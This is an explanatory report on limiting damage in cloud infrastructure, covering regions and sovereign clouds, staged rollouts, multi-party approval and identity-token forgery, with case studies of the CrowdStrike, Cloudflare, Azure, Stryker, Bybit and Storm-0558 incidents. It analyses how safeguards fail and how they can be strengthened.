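A stolen administrator's login works in every region, so an intruder who has one does not have to cross the boundary between them. The intruder may need to send a separate command to delete the databases in each region, but a short program can do that in a few minutes. Copies in a second region may not help either, because a system that copies every change also copies malicious ones, including deletions. The customer therefore needs older backups that the same login cannot delete.

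Customers can narrow this reach by giving each region a separate account with different administrators, as they can with cells. However, large customers often manage all their accounts through AWS Organizations, whose control plane is also in Northern Virginia. Whoever controls the organization's main account may be able to restrict or take over the others.

Someone who captured the IAM control plane at the vendor's level could change permissions in every commercial region, and the read-only copies would distribute the changes like any others. Static stability can make matters worse. If the control plane is down when a customer discovers a theft, each region keeps accepting the thief's permissions, because those were the last settings it received. An intruder who could interrupt the control plane after obtaining access would keep that access for longer.

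A partition limits the spread more firmly than a region does, because a stolen login does not work outside its own partition. AWS also states that the failure of a service such as IAM in one partition does not affect the others.

### Sovereign clouds

Some governments and companies also want a partition for political reasons. A sovereign cloud is designed to keep a country's or region's data and operations under local control. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, for example, has its own staff, customer accounts, keys and legal entity in the European Union. An administrator in Virginia should not be able to sign in and read a European ministry's files, and a failure of the main IAM control plane should not stop the ministry's staff from working.

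But the sovereign cloud still shares its code, updates and parent company with the rest of AWS. A defect or back door in the shared code would arrive with the next update, no matter how carefully local staff controlled their own logins. Staff could inspect or delay updates, but there is a lot of code to inspect, and each delay leaves known security holes open for longer.

A government order to the parent company is harder to assess. A local company with local staff can refuse an instruction from abroad, and may have a legal duty to do so. It is less clear whether they could keep the service running for long without the parent's engineers and updates. Some national clouds go further and hold their own signing keys, and a few have no connection to the vendor.

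Separation also removes features. A company that works in both the commercial and the sovereign cloud needs two sets of accounts and has to build its own way of moving data between the clouds, because AWS's tools for copying files and joining networks don't work across partitions. Some services may be missing, such as Route 53 Application Recovery Controller, which helps customers switch between regions in an emergency and exists only in the main commercial partition. Customers of the sovereign cloud also have to check which instructions apply to them. For example, AWS's *Resilience in Amazon Route 53* refers them to a separate guide for the differences.

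## What do staged and canary rollouts catch, and what gets past them?

Cells, regions and sovereign clouds usually get their software from one source, so a bad release can reach all of them. Staged rollouts are very good at catching faults that crash machines soon after a change arrives. They miss changes that skip the stages, as happened in several large outages since 2020, and changes that cause no symptoms until the last stage is over, a delay an attacker can arrange.

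### How a staged rollout works

Suppose a vendor has a million machines running its software and wants to give them a new version. A typical rollout has five steps:

1. The vendor tries the new version in a test environment, often with a copy of real traffic.
2. It installs the version on a canary of, say, 1,000 machines and leaves the others alone.
3. During the bake time, monitoring programs collect health signals from the canary, such as crashes, error rates and processor load, and compare them with signals from unchanged machines.
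4. If the signals look normal, the version goes to a larger wave, perhaps 10,000 machines, and another bake time follows. The waves grow until they cover every machine.
5. If the signals get worse at any point, the rollout system puts the old version back on the machines that had changed (an automatic rollback), or pauses and calls an engineer.

Operators often arrange the waves by geography. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) lists the order in Microsoft's Azure cloud: a test environment, a canary, a pilot group, a lightly used region, a busier region, one half of the paired regions and then the other half. More than a fifth of Azure's rollouts took over 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours.

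Comparing updated machines with unchanged ones matters because traffic rises and falls during the day. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fixed error limit catches gross failures but can also be exceeded on a busy afternoon. Unchanged machines get the same afternoon traffic, so comparing the two groups cancels out its effect. Meta's engineers also specify the stages at which each check runs, because a very small group may not handle enough requests for a reliable comparison.

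### How likely is a canary to show a fault?

Let *q* be the chance that one machine shows the fault during the bake time, and *n* the number of machines in the canary. One machine stays healthy with probability 1 − *q*. If the machines fail independently, all of them stay healthy with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one shows the fault is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this gives about 63%. A canary of 3,000 machines would raise it to 95%.

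| Chance per machine (*q*) | 100 machines | 1,000 machines | 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.997% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are upper limits, because machines also crash for unrelated reasons. Suppose one machine in 1,000 crashes during the bake time anyway, and the new version crashes one more in every 1,000. A canary of 1,000 machines would then average two crashes instead of one, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Gandalf, Azure's monitoring system, treats a count as abnormal when it differs from the forecast by more than four standard deviations. Under a rule like that, the canary would raise an alarm only if at least six machines crashed, which would happen about 2% of the time.

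*q* also depends on which machines are in the canary and how long the operator waits. Microsoft's gateway defect, for example, was worse on newer machines and lay dormant from July to November 2026. If a fault takes a day to develop, *q* is practically zero with a one-hour bake time.

If someone builds a change to stay quiet, *q* is zero however many machines the canary has. A canary can also pass because it received no traffic. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a design for updating robots and similar machines, includes a test confirming that such a canary goes forward instead of rolling back. This keeps releases moving, but it counts a lack of data as a sign of health.

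### What have companies measured?

Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day when Li and colleagues wrote, so a crash could have many possible causes. Gandalf counts each fault as a vote against software that arrived on the same machine shortly before it, and as evidence in favour of software that arrived after it. A quick analysis covers the hour after a change and takes about five minutes. A slower one covers the past 30 days to find faults that develop gradually.

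Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that run customers' programs. Li and colleagues reported that no bad rollout of this kind caused a major outage in that period, and that Gandalf stopped 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts before production. The percentage covers only rollouts that Gandalf caught, so it excludes faults that nobody noticed.

The paper reports that Gandalf had a detection rate of 99.8% for updates to Azure's control plane, over more than 1,200 regional rollouts, but this figure apparently includes the harmless rollouts that it correctly let through. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults, so it caught 37 of the 39 real faults, or about 95%. One missed fault left incomplete logs, and the other produced only generic timeout errors.

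People can also overrule a correct alarm. When Gandalf stopped one update at the canary stage, the team responsible believed the faults came from elsewhere, and the release manager asked to bypass the stop. Gandalf stopped the update again in the pilot regions, and the team then found that the update was at fault. Faults can also appear late. In one case, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after a network update because a script had missed one hardware version.

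Meta's newer figures are mostly about false alarms. Every change to its code or settings must pass health checks, and engineers who get too many false alarms stop investigating them or try to delete the check. To reduce false alarms, Meta let engineers test proposed checks against 30 days of past data and improved the default checks, which most teams never changed. The false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, and two senior engineers who reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures found the figure nearly right. KL and colleagues say only that the checks prevent "a significant number" of serious incidents each year, so outsiders cannot calculate how many faults get through.

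Choosing health signals for an AI model is harder, because a model can give worse answers without any errors or crashes. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a reviewer's average rating of an AI agent on a pre-release channel fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while scores on a technical checklist barely moved. The poorer version never reached production, but a rollout system that relied only on the checklist might have let it through. This evidence is thin, since one person gave almost all of the ratings. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on canary releases for models whose incoming data change over time.

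A canary also limits damage only after the rollout begins. *FIRE* (2026) describes a system in which engineers test a proposed change by letting some of its calls reach databases and other services that real customers are using. Those calls could overload a service and do damage while a colleague was still reviewing the change.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends customers new versions of the software and small files of detection rules, which let it respond to new attacks without changing the program.

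According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a version of its security software released in February 2024 introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The early rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never looked for the missing value, and several files went out without trouble. On 19 July the company sent a rule that did need the value. A validation program had approved the file because it assumed the software would supply all 21. The software read past the end of its list and crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, according to the figure KL and colleagues cite.

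Even a canary of ten machines would almost certainly have caught this fault. An affected machine crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of communication between programs, so *q* was probably close to 1. But CrowdStrike did not send its rule files out in stages. It now sends them to a canary and then to successive groups of customers, with a bake time between stages, and customers can choose when and where the files arrive.

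### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare already released its software in stages, starting with its own employees and then free customers. But it sent settings and data files everywhere at once, through a system that could reach 90% of its servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025).

One of these files listed the traits that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise bots (automated visitors). Cloudflare refreshed it every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. On 18 November a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, taking it from its usual 60 or so traits to more than the software's limit of 200. Programs that handle web traffic crashed when they received the file, and visitors to many websites got error pages.

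Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, which made the cause harder to find. Every five minutes the database produced a new file, which could be good or bad depending on which part produced it, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. An automated test had detected a problem by 11:31 UTC, but engineers didn't stop the file until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first failures, according to Cloudflare (2025). Cloudflare's later plan gives the duration as about two hours and ten minutes, which does not fit those times.

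On 5 December, Cloudflare was responding to a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To protect customers, it began increasing the amount of each request that its firewall examines, and it rolled out this change in stages. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they switched the tool off through the fast path. This second change reached the whole network in about a minute and triggered an error that had been in the code for years. The alarms came two minutes later (Cloudflare, 2025). For 25 minutes, the error affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

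In all three outages, and in Google's of June 2025, the software had been running for some time before new data triggered a defect. A staged release of the software could not have caught these defects because the triggering data did not exist yet, so the data needed its own staged rollout.

Cloudflare finished building its staged rollouts in spring 2026. A new component called Snapstone packages a settings change, releases it gradually, watches health signals and reverses the change automatically if they get worse. If the software can't read a new file, it should now keep using the previous one. Cloudflare has also split the system that runs customers' programs into independent copies, one of which serves only free customers. New versions go to free customers first and reach the most critical customers more slowly. Cloudflare says it started more than 50 of these rollouts in one week.

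Free customers therefore bear more of the risk, and a fault in a feature they don't use would not show up in their wave. Cloudflare expects a file like November's would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That is plausible, since the fault was immediate and obvious. But the company says its internal changes no longer spread instantly "in most cases", so some evidently still do. It also reworked its emergency access, after staff had trouble reaching their own tools during both outages.

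### When the rollout system fails

Azure Active Directory was the identity provider for Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft normally sent changes to it over several days through five groups of machines, or rings. The first ring held no customer data, and the second held only Microsoft's own users. On 28 September 2020, a defect made the rollout system misread the data describing an update and send the update to all five rings at once. The defect had also corrupted the data needed for automatic rollback, according to Microsoft's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*.

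Engineers noticed the problem within five minutes, but they had to bypass the rollout system and change the settings by hand. The trouble began at about 5:30 p.m. Eastern time and they finished at about 8 p.m., although the last affected parts took more than two hours longer, according to ZDNET. People who had already signed in mostly kept working. Many administrators could not sign in to the page where Microsoft was posting updates.

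A single defect disabled both safeguards, the rings and the rollback, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Microsoft planned a repair in two phases, but Azure Active Directory had another worldwide outage in March 2021, before the second phase was complete. Microsoft said in its *Notification* about that outage that the finished repair would prevent both kinds of failure (also reported in Redmond Channel Partner, 2021).

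A fault can also pass through every stage of a rollout system that is working as designed. Azure Front Door, which delivers web traffic from more than 200 sites, put its customers' settings through a series of health checks. On 29 October 2025, faulty settings loaded normally and passed every check. Servers crashed later, when a background task cleaned up old data. By then the system had saved the faulty settings as the "last known good" copy used for automatic rollback. Servers needed about four and a half hours to reload their settings, according to Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*.

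Earlier that month, the same protection system had blocked another set of bad settings, but engineers bypassed it during a manual cleanup and caused an outage mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft has since removed the bypass and made servers finish processing new settings before they report success, so that a crash appears within ten seconds at each stage. It also planned to run a separate process on every server, called the Food Taster, that handles no customer traffic and loads new settings before the other processes do.

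### What does waiting cost?

Staged rollouts delay good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose a vendor releases a security fix in five daily waves that cover 1%, 4%, 15%, 30% and 50% of its machines. Half the machines wait four days for the fix, and the average wait is a little over three days. Attackers can often find the vulnerability by studying the fix, so machines in the last wave might be at greater risk while they wait than they were before the release.

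Azure Front Door's schedule shows how operators balance speed and caution for different kinds of change.

| Change | Time before it applies everywhere |
|---|---|
| New software | 2–3 weeks |
| Shared security data, such as attack signatures | More than 12 hours |
| A customer's own settings, before the October 2025 outages | 5–10 minutes |
| A customer's own settings, in December 2025 | About 45 minutes |

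The last row shows how much the extra safeguards slow changes down. A customer who enters a wrong address for a website now waits about 45 minutes for the correction to reach every site, but Tiwari and colleagues wrote that Microsoft hoped to get closer to the old speed.

Fast rollout paths exist mainly for security, and the changes behind the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages all had a security purpose. An operator can sometimes protect a vulnerable program with a firewall rule while the fix goes out slowly. Cloudflare has argued that the architecture around a vulnerability matters more than the speed of the patch. Cloudflare sells this kind of protection, and its December outage began with work on it.

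Operators can also shorten the stages without removing them. In early 2018 Microsoft had to update millions of Azure machines quickly to protect them against the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws. It made Gandalf extremely sensitive for that rollout and accepted more false alarms, because it had enough engineers to investigate each one. Li and colleagues found that most catastrophic faults in Azure appeared within an hour of a change. It therefore seems worth running almost any urgent fix on a canary of a few hundred varied machines for ten minutes to an hour before releasing it more widely. This would miss slow faults, but it would probably have stopped the CrowdStrike file.

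### Malicious changes

If an intruder could send changes only through a staged rollout, an update that crashed or erased every machine it reached would probably get no further than the canary. The intruder would therefore prefer the fast path, which skips the stages. Commands that are not releases, such as an order to erase laptops, also skip the stages unless the operator has staged them too.

A quieter intruder could send a malicious program through the ordinary rollout waves. Health checks detect crashes, errors and heavy load, and a program that copies a few passwords may cause none of these. The intruder could also set the program to do nothing until a date after the last wave. Automatic rollback wouldn't help in either case, because no failed health check would trigger it.

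An intruder with enough access could also change the checks. Gandalf's developers can weight each kind of fault from 0 to 100 in a database table, and faults weighted 0 don't count. They need this to exclude expected events, such as restarts during an operating system update, but someone with a developer's stolen login could use it to hide the symptoms of an attack. The Azure Active Directory outage suggests a more direct method. Anyone able to write the data that assigns an update to rings might send it to all of them and disable the rollback.

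Staged rollouts still give people time to notice an attack. If a malicious version takes three weeks to reach everyone, a customer or employee might become suspicious before the rollout finishes.

Staged rollouts give operators time to catch a bad change, and operators could keep that time by limiting what can be sent through the fast path that skips the stages, for example to switching features off or restoring earlier versions. An intruder could still switch off a firewall rule or bring back a version with a known hole, but could not install new software everywhere at once. These limits would still allow serious accidents like Cloudflare's on 5 December, when its engineers were only switching something off.

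## Does requiring several people to approve a change stop a hijacked account?

An order to erase laptops usually takes effect at once, without a canary or a bake time, so operators need another way to stop malicious orders. Multi-party authorization requires more than one person to approve a sensitive action. It stops an intruder who holds one account, unless that account can appoint the other approvers or change the rule. It fails when one event captures or deceives all the approvers, as in a 2025 theft of about $1.5 billion.

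### Forms of approval

The form of multi-party approval most programmers know is code review, in which a colleague reads an engineer's proposed change before it joins the official source code. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, the company requires this for most of its code, and a system's owners must approve any change to it. An intruder with an engineer's login can still propose a back door, but a colleague would have to miss it during review.

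Approving a live command is quicker and gives the approver less to inspect. A request to erase forty laptops might come with a one-sentence explanation, and the approver has to decide whether it is plausible.

A quorum, or m-of-n rule, requires any *m* of *n* named people to approve a change. Under a three-of-five rule, work can continue when two people are unavailable.

In each of these forms, a program counts the approvals, and anyone who controls that program can skip the count. A threshold signature needs no counter because it splits a signing key (the secret that makes a command or a file acceptable to others) among several people. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three directors must be able to sign. A dealer picks a straight line that starts at 7, such as 7 + 5*x*, and gives each director its height at one point, which is 12 at *x* = 1, 17 at *x* = 2 and 22 at *x* = 3.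 One height reveals nothing about where the line starts, but any two determine it. The first two, for example, give 2 × 12 − 17 = 7.

The directors can sign without doing that sum. Suppose signing the message 3 means multiplying it by the key, which gives 21. The first director multiplies 3 by her own number and gets 36, the second gets 51, and 2 × 36 − 51 = 21. This is the correct signature, and nobody has put the key together. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that is practically impossible to reverse, because otherwise anyone could divide 21 by 3 to get the key. Some also create the shares without a dealer, so the whole key never exists in one place.

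### The Stryker attack, March 2026

Stryker, an American maker of surgical equipment, has 56,000 employees in 61 countries, according to Krebs on Security (2026). On 11 March 2026 an intruder used Microsoft Intune, its device management system, to erase the company's laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers. Stryker (2026) confirmed this in a letter from its chief executive five days later. The intruder did not need special software to erase them, because Intune has a wipe command for lost or retired devices.

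Stryker has not confirmed how the intruder obtained the power to send it. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* relays an anonymous source's account to the news site BleepingComputer. The source said the intruder took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a Microsoft tenant. An Intune administrator cannot ordinarily appoint a Global Administrator, so the stolen account presumably had other powers, or the source left out a step. Researchers at the security company Halcyon, cited in TechTarget's *News brief*, said that Intune administrator rights were enough for such an attack, so the intruder did not strictly need the new role.

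The number of devices is also uncertain. BleepingComputer's source put it at almost 80,000. Handala, a group that the security company Palo Alto Networks links to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility and said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. Stryker gave no figure in its letter. Handala had a reason to exaggerate, and it also claimed to have shut offices in 79 countries, 18 more than Stryker lists. The lower figure seems more plausible, at about 1.4 devices per employee, but it comes from one unnamed person.

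The damage extended to devices that Stryker did not own. An employee told the Irish Examiner that colleagues with Outlook on their personal phones had lost the data on them, as quoted by Krebs on Security. More than 5,000 workers in Ireland went home. The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and hospitals postponed some operations that needed patient-specific implants, according to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026). Stryker's medical products kept working because they did not depend on the company's internal Microsoft systems. According to MassDevice, Stryker reported in a regulatory filing of 9 April, about four weeks after the attack, that its factories were fully operational and that the attack had materially affected its first-quarter results.

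Stryker at first said it had found no malware, but corrected this on 23 March, saying the intruder had used a malicious file to run commands and hide activity. The intruder had therefore done more than sign in to a console with a stolen password, which matters when judging whether a second approver would have helped.

On 14 March, Microsoft (2026) advised Intune customers to give each administrator only the powers the job needs, to use sign-in methods that resist phishing, and to require a second approval for wipes, scripts and changes to administrators' roles. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), repeated this advice on 18 March in an alert that named Stryker. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) had recommended the approval feature almost exactly a year before the attack. Stryker does not say in its letter whether it had switched the feature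 on.

### Where is the rule enforced?

Intune's approval requirement is a setting in the same system that sends the commands. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes how it works. A company chooses a type of action, such as device wipes, and a group of people who may approve it. When an administrator requests a wipe, Intune holds the request until a different member of the group approves it. The requester must then return to complete it. The rule also applies to Global Administrators and to commands that a program sends through Intune's API. An intruder with a single administrator's login could request a wipe but not carry it out.

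But Intune can only check that the approving account is different from the requesting one, and one person can control both. McMurry (2026) argued in *CISA Got It Partially Right. Here's What They Missed* that an intruder with Global Administrator rights could create a second account, make it an approver and approve the wipe within minutes. If the intruder at Stryker did create a new Global Administrator account, as reported, they had already shown they could take the first of these steps.

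A company can partly answer this objection by also requiring approval for changes to Intune's roles and approval rules. An intruder could then no longer rewrite the rules through Intune alone. However, approvers qualify through membership in a security group, and Microsoft's identity service manages those groups for the whole tenant, so a Global Administrator can add members. The company therefore has to make the Global Administrator role hard to obtain, and McMurry recommends that nobody hold it permanently. Administrators would activate it for a limited time and confirm each activation with a physical security key, which a thief with a stolen login session would not have.

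McMurry, whose company sells threat monitoring, also proposes an automatic cut-off that ends an administrator's sessions after five wipes in fifteen minutes. SOCRadar, another security company, says Stryker's wipes reportedly ran from 05:00 to 08:00 UTC. Erasing 80,000 devices in three hours means about 440 a minute, so the fifth wipe would have come within the first second. Even if the cut-off had taken a minute to work, Stryker might have lost a few hundred devices instead of tens of thousands. This assumes the commands went out steadily. If the intruder sent them all at the start and the devices carried them out as they connected, ending the session would have been too late. A Global Administrator might also be able to disable the cut-off first.

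Microsoft warns that a company can lock itself out if it requires approval for role changes before it has set up the approvers, because setting them up is itself a role change. The company can recover by deleting the approval rule, waiting three to five minutes and repairing the roles. An intruder could also delete the rule and then change roles, unless deleting it requires a second person's approval.

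AWS introduced Multi-party approval in 2025, which deals with the appointment problem more directly. A company names a team of approvers and the minimum number who must agree. Changes to an active team need that team's approval, so a hijacked administrator cannot simply add two new accounts to it. One of the feature's first uses was to let a company recover protected backups after losing control of its main account. But approvers sign in through the AWS login service for a company's employees, so someone who controlled that service might be able to sign in as all of them.

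Google's internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, checks for approval when a program starts on Borg, the system that runs Google's programs. Borg's central controller verifies that the program meets a policy set by the service's owners. By default, the code and settings must come from Google's official source repository, which normally means that a second engineer has reviewed them, and a locked-down build system must have produced the program. The controller issues a certificate only to programs that pass, and a program needs that certificate to prove its identity to other services. An engineer's stolen login is therefore not enough to run an attacker's own program with access to users' emails. Changing the policy is a code change too, so it also needs a reviewer.

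Google's check has several exceptions. Services without sensitive data can have looser rules or none, a few others may skip the initial check, and Google doesn't review every change that outsiders make to the open-source code it imports. In an emergency, a developer can bypass the check by giving a reason, and the system then notifies the central security team and the service's owners. Google rechecks running programs at least once a day, but responds to violations by notifying the owners. Google gives no figures for attacks the system has stopped.

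The central controller also still performs the check, so someone who captured it could skip the check and issue certificates. A stricter design would store the approvers' public keys on each laptop, which would erase itself only if it received two valid signatures. This would protect against a captured console only if the console could not replace the laptop's software.

### The Bybit theft, February 2025

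Some cryptocurrency wallets come close to this stricter design. The exchange Bybit kept part of its customers' ether in a wallet that was a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program released ether only when enough of the wallet's owners had signed, each with their own key on their own hardware device. No administrator could switch the rule off, because thousands of independent computers ran the program.

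On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets. They viewed it on a web page run by Safe, the company that made the wallet software. Attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to add code to the page that acted only on transactions from particular wallets, including Bybit's. The page displayed the expected transfer but sent a different transaction to the signers' devices, which could not show it in an easily readable form. By signing, they replaced the wallet's program with one that the attackers controlled.

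The attackers then emptied the wallet without any more signatures. They took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, and restored the normal web page within minutes. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

The signature rule worked as designed. The signers held separate keys, but they all relied on the same web page to find out what they were signing. A threshold signature would have failed in the same way, since each person would have used a share of the key to sign the same false transaction. Signers could have caught the substitution by comparing the web page with the output of an independent program that decoded the transaction. A wallet could also delay changes to its own program by a day, which would give someone time to notice an unexpected change but would also delay legitimate repairs.

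### How much does a second approver add?

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance in a given year of taking over any one administrator's account by a method that affects only that account, such as a phishing message. If the attacker needs two particular accounts and the thefts are independent, the chance falls to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500, which is one-fiftieth of the chance for a single account.

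Now add a 0.5% chance of a common cause, an event that gives the attacker both accounts together, such as the capture of the identity provider. The total becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0054

or about 1 in 185, and the common cause accounts for 93% of it. A single administrator would face the same event, with a total risk of about 2.5%, so the second approver makes the company less than five times safer instead of fifty times. The individual thefts are unlikely to be independent either, because someone who can read one administrator's email has a much better chance of deceiving the next. These probabilities are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones, but the result depends mostly on the common cause under any reasonable choice.

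The same calculation works for quorums. The last column of the table shows how often too few approvers would be available, assuming each is out of reach 20% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Attacker succeeds, separate thefts only | Attacker succeeds, with common cause | Too few people available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 0.54% | 36% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.62% | 10% |
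| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.88% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.51% | 6% |

A larger pool makes approvers easier to reach but gives the attacker more accounts to choose from. Requiring more approvals can't lower the risk below the 0.5% that comes from the common cause. Once a company has two approvers, it probably gains more by making them less alike than by adding a third. For example, they could use separate login systems or different software to view the request.

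An intruder who takes over device management could compromise several approvers at once. If a company manages its approvers' laptops through Intune, the intruder could use Intune to install a program on them that approves requests in the approvers' names. This is a good reason to follow Microsoft's advice to require a second approval for scripts as well as wipes, and to give administrators separate, more secure workstations.

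Two dishonest employees can defeat the rule without any hacking by approving each other's requests. A government order can also defeat it by compelling all of a company's approvers. An approver at another organization or in another country might refuse to comply, but the company would then depend on that person for its ordinary work.

### Fatigue and delay

People who receive too many requests stop reading them. In 2022 an intruder got into Uber's systems after a contractor who had received repeated login prompts accepted one. At Meta, as the previous section described, engineers ignored health checks that raised too many false alarms. People who approve routine commands may well do the same. Intune's rule covers every wipe, retirement and deletion, whether of one phone or a whole fleet. A company with 100,000 devices that replaces a third of them each year would generate about 130 requests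 per working day if each request covered one device.

An inattentive approver still slows an attacker. At 130 approvals a day, erasing 80,000 devices one at a time would take more than 600 working days, and a single request to erase them all would stand out. The more serious danger is probably a small request with a large effect, such as making one more account an administrator. Companies can reduce approver fatigue by reserving approvals for role changes and bulk actions where their tools allow it. An AI system could also screen routine requests, though an intruder might learn to deceive it.

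Approval also delays urgent work, and at night a correction might wait longer for a second person than it took to write. Intune doesn't notify approvers when a request arrives, so Microsoft suggests contacting them directly. Unprocessed requests expire after three days, and while a request for an item is pending, nobody can submit another for it.

One reply is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Intune's approval rule for device actions doesn't cover remote locking, so one administrator can still lock a stolen phone immediately. A hijacked account could also lock many phones, but that would destroy nothing, and the company could unlock them later.

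Another reply is an emergency route, and Microsoft advises customers to document one and review each use afterwards. Google's bypass works the same way and also sends an immediate notification. These checks would probably deter a spy, who needs to stay unnoticed for months. They would do much less against an intruder like the one at Stryker, who wanted to destroy data and had nothing to lose by being noticed once the devices were wiped. To stop that intruder, the emergency route would have to alert every approver and then delay any destructive command, perhaps by ten minutes.

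## What can a stolen signing key or a captured identity provider reach?

A second approver adds little protection against an attacker who captures the identity provider, because that attacker can sign in as both approvers. The provider signs every token it issues with a signing key, and anyone who copies that key can forge tokens in other people's names without their passwords. What a forged token can reach depends on what each service checks before accepting it. In 2023, an attacker with one stolen key could open almost any mailbox in Microsoft's email service for organizations, because the service skipped a check.

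### How a service checks a token

Suppose a nurse opens her email at the start of a shift.

1. The email service sends her browser to the hospital's identity provider.
2. The identity provider checks her password and a code from her phone.
3. It writes a token that names her and signs it with the signing key.
4. Her browser passes the token to the email service.
5. The email service checks the token and opens her mailbox.

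*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is a draft from the US standards agency NIST. It requires a token to contain a signature, the issuer, the user, the audience (the service it is meant for), the time of issue, the period of validity, the time the user last signed in, and an identifier that stops someone from presenting the same token twice.

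Most identity providers sign with a pair of keys, a secret private key and a public key that anyone can look up. Suppose the private key is 7 and the public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33. To sign the message 2, the provider raises it to the 7th power, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. A service checks the signature by raising 29 to the 3rd power, which gives 24,389, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 2, the original message, so the signature must come from someone who had the 7. With numbers this small anyone could work out the 7, but real keys of this type usually have more than 600 digits.

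The email service can check a token's signature with the public key alone, so it doesn't have to contact the identity provider about every token. This saves time, and people who already have tokens can keep working while the identity provider is down. But the service can't distinguish a token the provider issued from one a thief signed with the provider's key.

A signature also shows only who wrote the token, so the service has to check whether the token is right for the request.

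| Check | What the service confirms | What can happen if it skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A trusted key signed exactly this text | Anyone can write a token |
| Issuer | The key belongs to the identity provider for these accounts | A key for one kind of account opens another kind |
| Audience | The token is meant for this service | A token for the canteen menu opens the payroll |
| Tenant | The token comes from the customer whose data the user wants | One customer's token opens another customer's data |
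| Expiry | The token is still valid | A stolen token works forever |

The checks on audience, tenant and expiry work well against a thief who has copied one genuine token, because any change to the token would invalidate its signature. They do much less against a thief who has the signing key and can sign tokens with any audience, tenant and expiry time. To limit that thief, the service has to know which accounts each key may sign for and reject tokens for any others.

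### Forged tokens in 2020 and 2023

In 2020, intruders got into many organizations through a tampered update to SolarWinds network management software. At some of them, the intruders took over Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft software that lets an organization run its own identity provider and use its logins for cloud services. As Mascellino (2026) recounts in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, they then forged login statements to get around multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a phone code. US federal agencies were among the victims. The forgeries worked because a forged statement replaces the whole sign-in, including the second proof. But an organization's signing key works only with services that trust that organization, so the intruders needed a new key for each victim.

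A cloud vendor's key can reach much further. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, linked the group to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

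Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft signs tokens for organizations with separate keys, so the consumer key should not have opened anyone's work email. But at customers' request, Microsoft had listed the public keys of both systems at one web address, without adequately updating the software that it and its partners used to check tokens. The email service therefore confirmed that a Microsoft key had signed the token, but not that the key was valid for organizations. The Board concluded that the key could open essentially any Exchange Online account. The group used little of this access, apparently because it was interested mainly in relations with China.

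The key was also old. It dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft already replaced the keys for organizations automatically, but its staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to this manual process and stopped replacing consumer keys. This was a reasonable way to avoid another outage, but it left the 2016 key valid for two more years. Microsoft also had no alarm to warn the responsible teams about a key's age.

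When the Board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key, despite investigating 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it had published a theory that the key leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when its system fails. Microsoft had found no crash dump containing the key, and took six months to correct the statement. Mascellino describes the key as exposed by mistake, but the Board did not establish that.

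Microsoft also suspected a connection with an earlier intrusion, though it gave the Board no specific evidence. Between April and August 2021, the same group used an engineer's compromised device to capture a login token and enter Microsoft's corporate network. If the group took the key then, it would already have been useless had Microsoft retired it on schedule in March.

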